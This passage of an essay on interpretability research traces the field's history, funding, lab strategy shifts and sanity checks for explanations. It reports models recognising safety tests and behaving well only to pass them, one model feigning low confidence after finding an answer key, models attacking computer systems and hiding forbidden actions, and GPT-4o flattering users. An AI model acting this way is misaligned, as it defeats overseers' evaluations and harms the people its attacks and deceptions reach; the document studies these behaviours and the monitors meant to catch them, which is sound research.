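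Language-processing researchers mostly published at peer-reviewed conferences, while safety researchers often posted results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. Posts can appear within days and include failed experiments, which conferences seldom accept. But some language-processing researchers complained that the newcomers from safety research were rediscovering known results because they hadn't read the older papers.

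Much of the new community studying network internals came in through AI safety, with different questions from the start. Some individuals did switch methods, but Saphra and Wiegreffe's history does not support explaining the shift simply as saliency-map users moving on after the maps failed. Language-processing researchers had also been looking inside networks for years. Many of them later called their own work mechanistic, which makes the change look more abrupt than it was.

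The author list in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of who belonged to the field by January 2025. Of the first 25 authors, six worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, five at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, seven at universities, and the other seven at smaller companies, non-profit organisations and research groups. DARPA's development teams had also mixed companies and universities, but they included no AI safety organisation and no laboratory building the most capable commercial models.

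Counts of researchers are rough. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the podcast *80,000 Hours* in September 2025, wrote that the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers take networks apart to see how they work. The two figures are compatible because the second covers only the most ambitious part of the field and counts part-time researchers as fractions.

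The older field also continued. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified 617 papers from just three conferences over two years, which makes it hard to believe that explainability research disappeared when chatbots arrived. However, the figure counts papers, so it can't be compared with counts of researchers, and it doesn't separate feature attribution from newer methods.

### People who worked on both sides

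Wiegreffe has worked on both sides of the divide. She co-wrote the 2019 reply to *Attention is not Explanation*, then studied whether the reasons that models write match their predictions. In 2025 she and Iván Arcuschin of the loan study helped write *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic methods. One of its tests was whether a method could find where a network stores a particular intermediate result. On this test, the components found by sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's ordinary neurons.

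Been Kim, a researcher at Google, helped develop SmoothGrad in 2017. A year later, she co-wrote the sanity checks for saliency maps, and then the impossibility theorem for feature attribution. In 2025, Kim and Nanda were among the co-authors of *Because we have LLMs, we can and should pursue agentic interpretability*. It proposes that a language model should help people understand it through conversation, adapting its explanations to what it has learned about them. The idea resembles the Berkeley team's "rational" explanations and carries the same risk that the model will become better at satisfying the listener than at describing itself.

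Oana-Maria Camburu kept studying written explanations as the models changed. She led the work on e-SNLI in 2018, when networks still learned to explain by imitating human reasons. By 2023 and 2024, models could write explanations without such training, and Camburu co-authored the tests by Atanasova and by Siegel of whether those explanations were faithful. She had already studied much the same question in 2019, when she searched for contradictions in a model's explanations.

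Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research did something similar for user studies. She co-authored the apartment-price experiments, the study of data scientists reading SHAP charts, and the 2025 experiment on explanations from a language model.

Some researchers brought their methods from the older explainability field into mechanistic interpretability. Gunning's 2017 slides feature Network Dissection, a method for labelling a network's neurons by finding the pictures that activate them. David Bau, who led that work at MIT, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. We can't tell from a few careers how typical such moves were, but the newer community did have access to people who knew the older field's failures first-hand.

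### What the new funders wanted

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was an important early source of money. In October 2021, it requested research proposals in four areas of AI safety, one of which was interpretability. Olah wrote the description of that area. ChatGPT came out a year later, so the arrival of chatbots can't have caused the request. Chatbots may still have helped the field grow by giving researchers more interesting models to study and making the risks easier for outsiders to imagine.

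In February 2025 the organisation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, announced a much larger call, with about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. The call covered interpretability and other topics, including how to get models to do more of their reasoning in writing. Its main concern was helping developers and safety researchers detect dangerous behaviour, rather than helping customers understand individual decisions.

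Governments also began to fund interpretability research as a safety measure. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million backed by several governments, companies and charities. It offered grants of up to £1 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control, including work on understanding models' internals. This research, too, is mainly for people who build or test models.

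The US government's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, called for investment in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs". It put DARPA in charge of a new programme, in collaboration with two civilian agencies, but did not set a budget. One reason it gave was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and national security. DARPA had made a similar argument in 2017, but the new plan groups interpretability with ways of keeping a model under control, whereas DARPA's earlier programme grouped it with psychology and the design of explanations for users.

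A large new source of money appeared for work aimed at an audience other than ordinary users, but these sums do not show whether spending on explanations for ordinary users fell. The sums cover different periods and purposes, and the largest developers do not normally publish what they spend on interpretability. The European court ruling on credit decisions also gives companies a new reason to pay for explanations that customers can use.

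### Goodfire and OpenAI

Goodfire, an American start-up founded in 2024, sells tools for examining and changing the internals of models. One of its founders, Tom McGrath, had worked on interpretability at DeepMind. Investors, including Anthropic, put in $50 million in April 2025, after a first round of $7 million in August 2024. The company raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

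Later in 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times that valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with the start-up several times while staff were investigating how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches that summer. Goodfire turned the offer down because its leaders thought they could be more valuable if they didn't sell, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

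The two companies agreed on a smaller arrangement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs and work on alignment, which means trying to make models behave as their developers intend. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

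The breaches are a plausible reason for OpenAI's interest, since Goodfire claims its tools can help explain why a model attacked a computer system. But the timing alone doesn't show that the breaches caused the talks. OpenAI had other reasons to want such tools, including the difficulty of monitoring GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning.

The agreement also differs greatly from DARPA's idea of an explanation for the person using a system. If Goodfire finds that a training run has made a model more likely to deceive, OpenAI's engineers can change the training. The bank's applicant may benefit from a better model, but she won't learn anything about her application.

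### Google DeepMind changes course

While this money was arriving, some leading researchers were losing confidence in the field's most ambitious aim. This was to reverse-engineer a network by identifying its parts and working out how they produce all its behaviour. Wiblin reported in September 2025 that Nanda now considered the most ambitious version "probably dead".

Nanda led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. On 1 December 2025, he, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems whose solutions could make advanced AI safer. They were disappointed with their own and other people's progress. They also thought that most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, which involved large models working as agents and writing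 long chains of thought.

Sparse autoencoders were the main disappointment. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping for a readable version of any set of activations. They judged their progress by how closely an autoencoder could copy the activations, and these scores improved. A perfect copy would have been excellent but was never likely, and nobody could tell how much error was acceptable or what a slightly better copy would let anyone do.

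The team learned more by testing the method on specific tasks. Contrary to their expectations, classifiers built from a few readable components mostly did not handle unfamiliar examples better than ordinary ones. In results published in March 2025, for instance, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations was better than one built from such components at spotting harmful requests of a kind it had not seen before. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly when researchers used them to make models forget information.

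The method was better at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. It had helped researchers find a hidden goal in a model and discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. The team therefore did not call the method useless, but they reduced their work on it because they thought its results did not justify how much effort the field was putting in.

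The team's favourite example of the new approach came from Lindsey's group at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. The researchers compared its activations on two prompts, only one of which described a situation that looked like a test. This gave them a list of numbers associated with being tested. When they subtracted these numbers from the model's activations while it worked, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

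This is concept injection in reverse, and it required neither a complete account of the network nor a sparse autoencoder. Autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method. The 8% is uncertain because changing a model's activations can have side effects that look like bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues regard ruling this out as one of the main difficulties of such experiments. Still, the original 0% was clearly misleading, and the intervention allowed Anthropic to see that.

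The team now recommends that researchers pick a task with a measurable result and try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt and reading the chain of thought. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people could test the claim by finding the smallest change to the prompt that stops the deception. This brings mechanistic researchers back to text that many of them had distrusted, though they use it as a source of hypotheses to check rather than a final explanation.

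There is good evidence that the weak results for autoencoders contributed to the change, because the team published those results and cut back its autoencoder work months before announcing its new direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda also cited the Sonnet case as an influence. But the team said the strongest argument for the change was that its new approach was already producing more useful work.

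Readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, disagreed about whether this was wise. One commenter argued that researchers make the most important discoveries by following their curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks these can substantially reduce the risk should generally prefer them. A long-standing critic wrote that the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's deference to a few admired researchers.

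The objection about curiosity has some merit, since requiring a measurable task for every project would favour questions people already know how to ask. Nanda and colleagues leave room for open-ended work, but limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task to test it on. They describe reverse-engineering as one bet among several and do not ask everyone to stop working on it. Their stronger point is that an ambitious project should eventually help with something, and sparse autoencoders had attracted enormous effort before anyone could show that they helped.

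### Anthropic follows a year later

Anthropic had been the most prominent supporter of the ambitious aim. Its interpretability team writes on its website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that it wants to understand how models work in order to plan for safe AI. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to be able to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

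On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had focused on fully explaining how networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models at different levels of abstraction, so that it can describe some aspects of their behaviour without tracing every part.

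Two of Lindsey's reasons come from recent events. First, models' written reasoning may become less useful for finding problems, as the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest, so Anthropic wants monitors that read activations directly. Second, Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and Anthropic has to explain the causes to the public.

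A complete account of a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult, while translating activations into text was turning out to be easier. Anthropic already bases monitors of its working models on such translation tools, which are related to the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Amodei's target for 2027 therefore still looks distant.

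The two announcements came almost exactly a year apart and have a lot in common. The teams knew each other's work well, and Google DeepMind's main example had come from Lindsey's group, so the similarities don't show that Anthropic copied Google DeepMind. Their reasons also partly differed. Nanda and colleagues suggested reading the chain of thought because it was one of the simplest methods available. A year later, Anthropic wanted to read activations partly because the chain of thought was becoming less informative.

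The teams gave these reasons for their own decisions, and companies have an interest in presenting such changes as progress. The published autoencoder results and the security incidents make the reasons credible. Other influences, such as pressure to support the next product release, may also have mattered, but the announcements alone can't show how much.

### A dissenting view

Some researchers think the ambitious aim is more achievable than either announcement suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire questions the reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous one in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons when it has too few for everything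 it learns. If that is right, researchers have to untangle those concepts before they can study the network, and a sparse autoencoder is a tool for doing so.

Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. He blames faults in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, including language models.

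Altman was particularly interested in this work during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. His interest shows that the work had influence, but not that it is right. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. People can find a neuron easy to label even if the label misses part of what the neuron does. A network with a trillion weights could also have millions of readable neurons whose combined behaviour nobody can follow.

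Cammarata's idea fits one result from *MIB*, in which sparse autoencoders offered no advantage over ordinary neurons. If Cammarata is right, the weak results at Google DeepMind may be evidence against sparse autoencoders more than against the aim of understanding networks. Researchers could test this by using neurons for the tasks that autoencoders did badly, such as recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, and comparing the results with those of a simple classifier.

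## Which earlier lessons carried over, and which were forgotten?

The tests of saliency maps and surrogate models taught four lessons, and the experiments on users added a fifth. Later papers that repeat these lessons in their introductions are easy to find, so the table uses a stricter standard, which is whether researchers apply the lessons in their work.

| Lesson | It carried over if researchers now... | They forgot it if they... |
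|---|---|---|
| A convincing explanation can be unfaithful | test whether the stated reasons affected the output | offer readable text as an explanation without a test |
| An explanation should change when the model changes in a way that matters | compare trained networks with untrained or altered ones | report scores that an untrained network could also get |
| Someone can make an explanation look good while the model does something else | run tests that assume a motive to mislead | assume good faith |
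| Methods that answer different questions will disagree | state their question and look for rival explanations | report one explanation as the only one |
| Explanations need testing on the people who use them | measure what readers can do with them | rely on automatic scores or on ratings |

### Readable text as an explanation

Researchers who study explanations mostly learned the first lesson. Experiments on chains of thought by Lanham, Turpin and others all start from the suspicion that a model's stated reason may sound good without being the real one. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but nobody checked whether the tests were any good.

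The many researchers who use chains of thought for other purposes have a weaker record. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Fazl Barez and colleagues, surveyed the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chains of thought in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. A program picked out the four most relevant passages of each paper, and GPT-4o used them to classify it. GPT-4o classified 244 papers as building a chain of thought into a model or dataset and presenting it as making the system interpretable, and another 34 as calling chains of thought interpretable without building on the idea.

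The researchers told GPT-4o that chains of thought are not interpretable, then asked it whether the paper claimed otherwise. This leading prompt probably did not inflate the total much, because when the researchers classified the latest 100 papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83% and put its false-positive rate at 5%.

It is less clear what the 244 papers did wrong. A paper could call a chain of thought interpretable simply because people can read it, and also test whether it affected the answer. GPT-4o's instructions did not cover such tests, so the count measures how common the claim is, and the lesson may have been forgotten in only some of those papers.

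The figures for high-stakes fields are higher but come from very few papers. In medicine, 16 of 42 papers (38%) made the claim. If those 42 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 53%, so medicine may hardly differ from the average. For autonomous vehicles, the count was 17 of 27 (63%), with a range of roughly 44% to 78%, so the difference from the average is probably real. The 25% for law is one paper out of four.

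The monthly share moved between 17% and 37% with no clear decline, although evidence against the claim had been accumulating since 2023.

Sometimes later work kept a term but not its original meaning. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, cites both Barez's warning and Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on faithfulness, but defines faithfulness as how well an explanation reflects the true relationships in the data. If late payments do predict default, an explanation that mentions them would be faithful in Li's sense even if the bank's model had ignored them. Li's measure is reasonable if the goal is better predictions, as Li's was, but it would not show the applicant why the model refused her.

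The lesson also applies to the descriptions that natural language autoencoders write. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual claims in these descriptions with false ones and found that the activations rebuilt from them often stayed the same. For one publicly released system, as few as 2% of the specific claims affected the rebuilt activations. A description of the bank's model could therefore give the wrong debt ratio without making the reconstruction worse, as long as the gist was right.

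Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that chosen facts are easy to recover from its activations. This worked in small models with almost no loss in performance. This approach is closer to Rudin's advice to build a model people can read than to explaining an existing model.

### Readable parts in untrained networks

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues revived the randomisation check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They cited Adebayo's sanity checks and applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, comparing trained language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights with versions whose weights were random.

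To score each component, a Llama model read texts that activated it and wrote a label for it, then used the label to predict which words in other texts would activate the component. In the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where the numbers representing each word changed every time the word appeared.

The control suggests why random networks scored so well. Even with random weights, a network produces much the same activations each time the word "file" appears, so an autoencoder can find a component for "file" and a language model can easily label it. Components from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained networks, components from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The autoencoders may have described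 both kinds of network correctly, but the score did not distinguish the trained networks from the random ones.

Anthropic had already run this check in 2023, in its first paper on sparse autoencoders, as commenters on LessWrong pointed out in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. The random version of the paper's single-layer network produced many single-word components, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The scores also clearly separated the trained and random versions. Heap and colleagues found that this gap narrowed as models grew, so the check needed repeating on large models even though the result on a tiny one had been reassuring. They asked for the check to become routine, which suggests that researchers weren't running it regularly.

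In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. The table compares these partly randomised autoencoders with fully trained ones. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the components' labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
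| Detecting a concept from a few components | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the versions that came close to full training was only partly tied to its random starting point. Each component's pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its initial value. Since 0.8² is 0.64, training could still determine about a third of the pattern, which may be enough to learn something useful.

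A second experiment is harder to dismiss because the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version of the test where every feature was equally common. So autoencoders can find the right features, but reconstructing the activations well does not show that they have.

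*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the complaint to most of the field. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. The paper cites work in which feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene on a network's parts gave similarly spurious results on untrained networks. In its own example, a simple classifier could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of a language model with random weights.

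It recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of randomised networks. Twenty randomised networks are enough for the usual 5% standard of significance, because the result from the real network would beat all twenty by luck only once in 21 times. This takes minutes for many methods. It takes longer for sparse autoencoders, because a new one has to be trained for each randomised network, and Korznikov's took about 12 hours each.

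Some researchers now build such checks into their methods. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a way of labelling components that respond to several concepts, and includes a version with randomly assigned texts. The labels from that version scored almost at chance, as they should.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalisers on altered copies of the models they had learned to describe. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The verbalisers' descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. The verbalisers had not been trained on the altered copies, so they could not have memorised the word. They might still have inferred it from the hints in the text, a weakness researchers call text inversion.

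### Where the old tests do not fit

Randomising a language model's weights would be almost useless as a test of its chain of thought. Any model would then write gibberish, so its chain of thought would change and it would pass. It is more useful to make a small, deliberate change, such as training a model to prefer certain loans, and check whether its stated reasons change too.

Written reasons also differ from heat maps because asking for them can change the decision. A bank can make a heat map for a refused application without affecting the outcome, but Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a language model to explain itself affects its accuracy. If the bank asks for reasons only when an auditor visits, the auditor is examining a different procedure from the one that refused the applicant.

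The lesson about disagreement needs a similar adjustment, because conflicting reasons may come from separate runs. Both reasons can then be accurate, as in Camburu's example of the dog, because the text written in each run could have led to that run's decision.

### Who might be misleading whom?

Slack and colleagues imagined a company deceiving a regulator. Newer research is usually concerned with deception by the model itself. OpenAI's tests of whether models can control their chains of thought and Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden aim both allow for the possibility that a model will try to look better than it is. Safety researchers may be more suspicious of models in this respect than earlier explainability researchers were.

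They have also found something very like the detector in Slack's attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise tests, although nobody intended to teach it this. Claude Mythos Preview had the same problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, Anthropic estimated from the model's activations that it recognised between 8% and 17% of tests as tests. Suppressing that recognition modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour.

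In another case, Mythos Preview came across an answer key. A description of its activations suggested that it would give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious. The description alone could have been a guess, but the model then answered that way.

Slack's original scenario, in which a company deliberately hides its model's bias, seems to get less attention. Yet for a loan applicant, a dishonest company is at least as plausible a threat as a scheming model. A bank could instruct or train its model to give only respectable reasons for its decisions. Most tests of chains of thought assume that the tester has full access to the model and wants to know the truth. A regulator might have neither the chain of thought nor the activations, and for many commercial models would see only a summary written by the company's own software.

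### Several explanations of the same behaviour

Looking inside a network does not necessarily settle disagreements between explanations, even though there is only one network to describe. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that the standards of mechanistic interpretability do not guarantee a single explanation for a given behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that exhaustive searches of very small networks found many incompatible explanations, even among those that were both accurate and as simple as possible.

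The paper describes an explanation as a simplified model that predicts the answers to questions about the network. Its average error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(q(f),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

where *q* is a question such as "what happens if we switch off this part?", *q*(*f*) is the network's actual answer, *S*<sub>e</sub>(*q*) is the answer that explanation *e* predicts, and *D* measures the difference. If two explanations tie for the lowest error, those questions cannot decide between them.

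Suppose the bank's network has one route that leads to refusal when an applicant has high debts and another that does so when an applicant has late payments. This applicant has both. A researcher switches off everything except the debt route, still gets a refusal, and concludes that the applicant's debts explain it. A colleague keeps only the late-payment route, also gets a refusal, and concludes that the late payments explain it. They can settle the disagreement by running each other's experiment, which shows that either route is enough.

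This goes beyond the earlier lesson, because these two researchers asked the same question and applied the same standard. The problem persists. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, notes that researchers who find one route often can't tell whether it is sufficient or one of several. It adds that most current methods explain how a network produced a single token, so an explanation of why it wrote "reject" could leave out the page of reasoning before that word.

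The old mistake of reading a positive score as a push towards the output is just as easy to make with a network's components. According to Astral Codex Ten, components labelled as security risks and unsafe code were active when Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions on a computer. Blocking them made the model more aggressive, even though their activity suggested that they drove the behaviour. The model had apparently been using them to recognise danger and hold back. Anthropic learned this by running the experiment, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended.

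In ordinary practice, people check explanations less carefully. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% either had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. Those who want to test it have to choose among measures that conflict, both for chains of thought and for saliency maps.

### Testing explanations on people

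Machine learning researchers have followed the fifth lesson least. Only 11% of the 617 papers included a user study, while five times as many claimed to test faithfulness. Four of the 34 people surveyed had run a user study.

These figures exclude conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are common. Researchers there still apply the lesson, as do those who run experiments on explanations written by language models. This looks more like a division of labour than forgetting. One group invents methods, and another finds out, sometimes years later, whether they help anyone.

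In some newer research, a language model replaces the human reader. Heap's labels went from one run of a Llama model to another, and no person had to understand them. This test is sensible if an automated monitor will read the labels, but it is a poor guide to whether a loan officer would understand them, let alone a refused applicant. When the readers are human, it also matters who they are. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a layperson may be convinced by medical terms that a doctor would recognise as nonsense.

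Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't constantly run user studies could keep using automatic scores if they first check, on a specific task, that better scores go with better decisions by people. They exempt research that aims only at a scientific understanding of networks, which seems fair as long as nobody presents the results as explanations for users.

### Forgotten, or never learned?

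Many researchers had never read the older work, so they had no lessons from it to forget. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that language-processing researchers who studied the insides of networks were at first mostly unaware of mechanistic research, and that some of them complained that the newcomers from AI safety did not know their work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a simpler account, in which the field arose in response to the limits of saliency maps, LIME and SHAP. That may be true of David Bau and Been Kim, but probably not of many who came from AI safety.

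Heap and colleagues trace the idea behind sparse autoencoders to 1990s work on vision, which explained brain cells as picking out a few active elements from each image. In his song parody *Methodological disaster zone*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts teases the field by listing similar earlier methods, including SPINE, which had already produced sparse, readable word representations.

Anthropic's 2023 check on random weights may be another case of rediscovery. The researchers said they wanted to know how much of their result came from patterns in the text alone, which is a good reason to run the check and doesn't require knowing about saliency maps. Hint tests also resemble the LIME experiment with wolves and snow, since in both the researchers planted a cause and then looked for it in the explanation. When two groups arrive at the same test separately, this is some evidence that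 the test is good, but the second group has spent time working out something it could have read.

### Is the old record a reason to give up?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, May 2025) cited the failures of earlier methods to argue for spending less on mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism came from someone concerned about AI risk.

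Part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is about size. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. Compressing a model a billionfold must lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The rest of their argument is a list of disappointing results: the saliency maps that failed Adebayo's sanity checks; a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning vanished when researchers tried a different dataset; a months-long study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, whose findings held up less well after a slight change to the task; and sparse autoencoders. They call the returns "roughly nonexistent".

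The newsletter version of the list said that Google DeepMind was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability. The website version, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), correctly says this only of sparse autoencoders. The difference matters because a team that drops one method has not given up on the field.

The argument about size is a stronger version of Jacovi and Goldberg's case against expecting strict faithfulness. Their answer was to judge explanations on particular tasks, and it applies here too. For example, an engineer who wants to know why a model replied in Russian does not need a summary of the whole network.

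Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered similar objections that August without naming Hendrycks. He argued that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can inspect every part, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He also disputed criticism of the field's record, citing Zeiler and Fergus, who covered patches of an image to see what a network relied on and in 2013 used what they learned to build one of the best image classifiers of the time. But Potts conceded that he could not cite a success in safety. When GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, OpenAI found and fixed the problem without any mechanistic analysis, as far as the public knows.

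Both essays are now somewhat out of date. Since then, Anthropic has used activations to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on its safety tests was misleading, and to trace the stray Russian replies to faulty training data. These successes are modest, and neither required the complete account of the network that Hendrycks and Hiscott thought hopeless. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that interpretability research has produced roughly nothing.

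Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. A LessWrong reader asked in *focus should no longer be put into SAEs...?* why this could not coexist with sparse autoencoders. A researcher answering in *SAE vs. RepE* accepted that autoencoders need to be compared with strong simple methods, but was still excited about finding all of a model's features without deciding in advance what to look for.

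Anthropic's work on Sonnet resembles representation engineering more than reverse-engineering, which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's case. But some of the problems they cite against reverse-engineering also affect representation engineering, the approach they prefer. Classifiers trained on activations can also find information in random networks, so researchers need to check a pattern labelled "honesty" the same way they would check a component of a sparse autoencoder, by comparing it with results from an untrained network and testing what happens when they change it.
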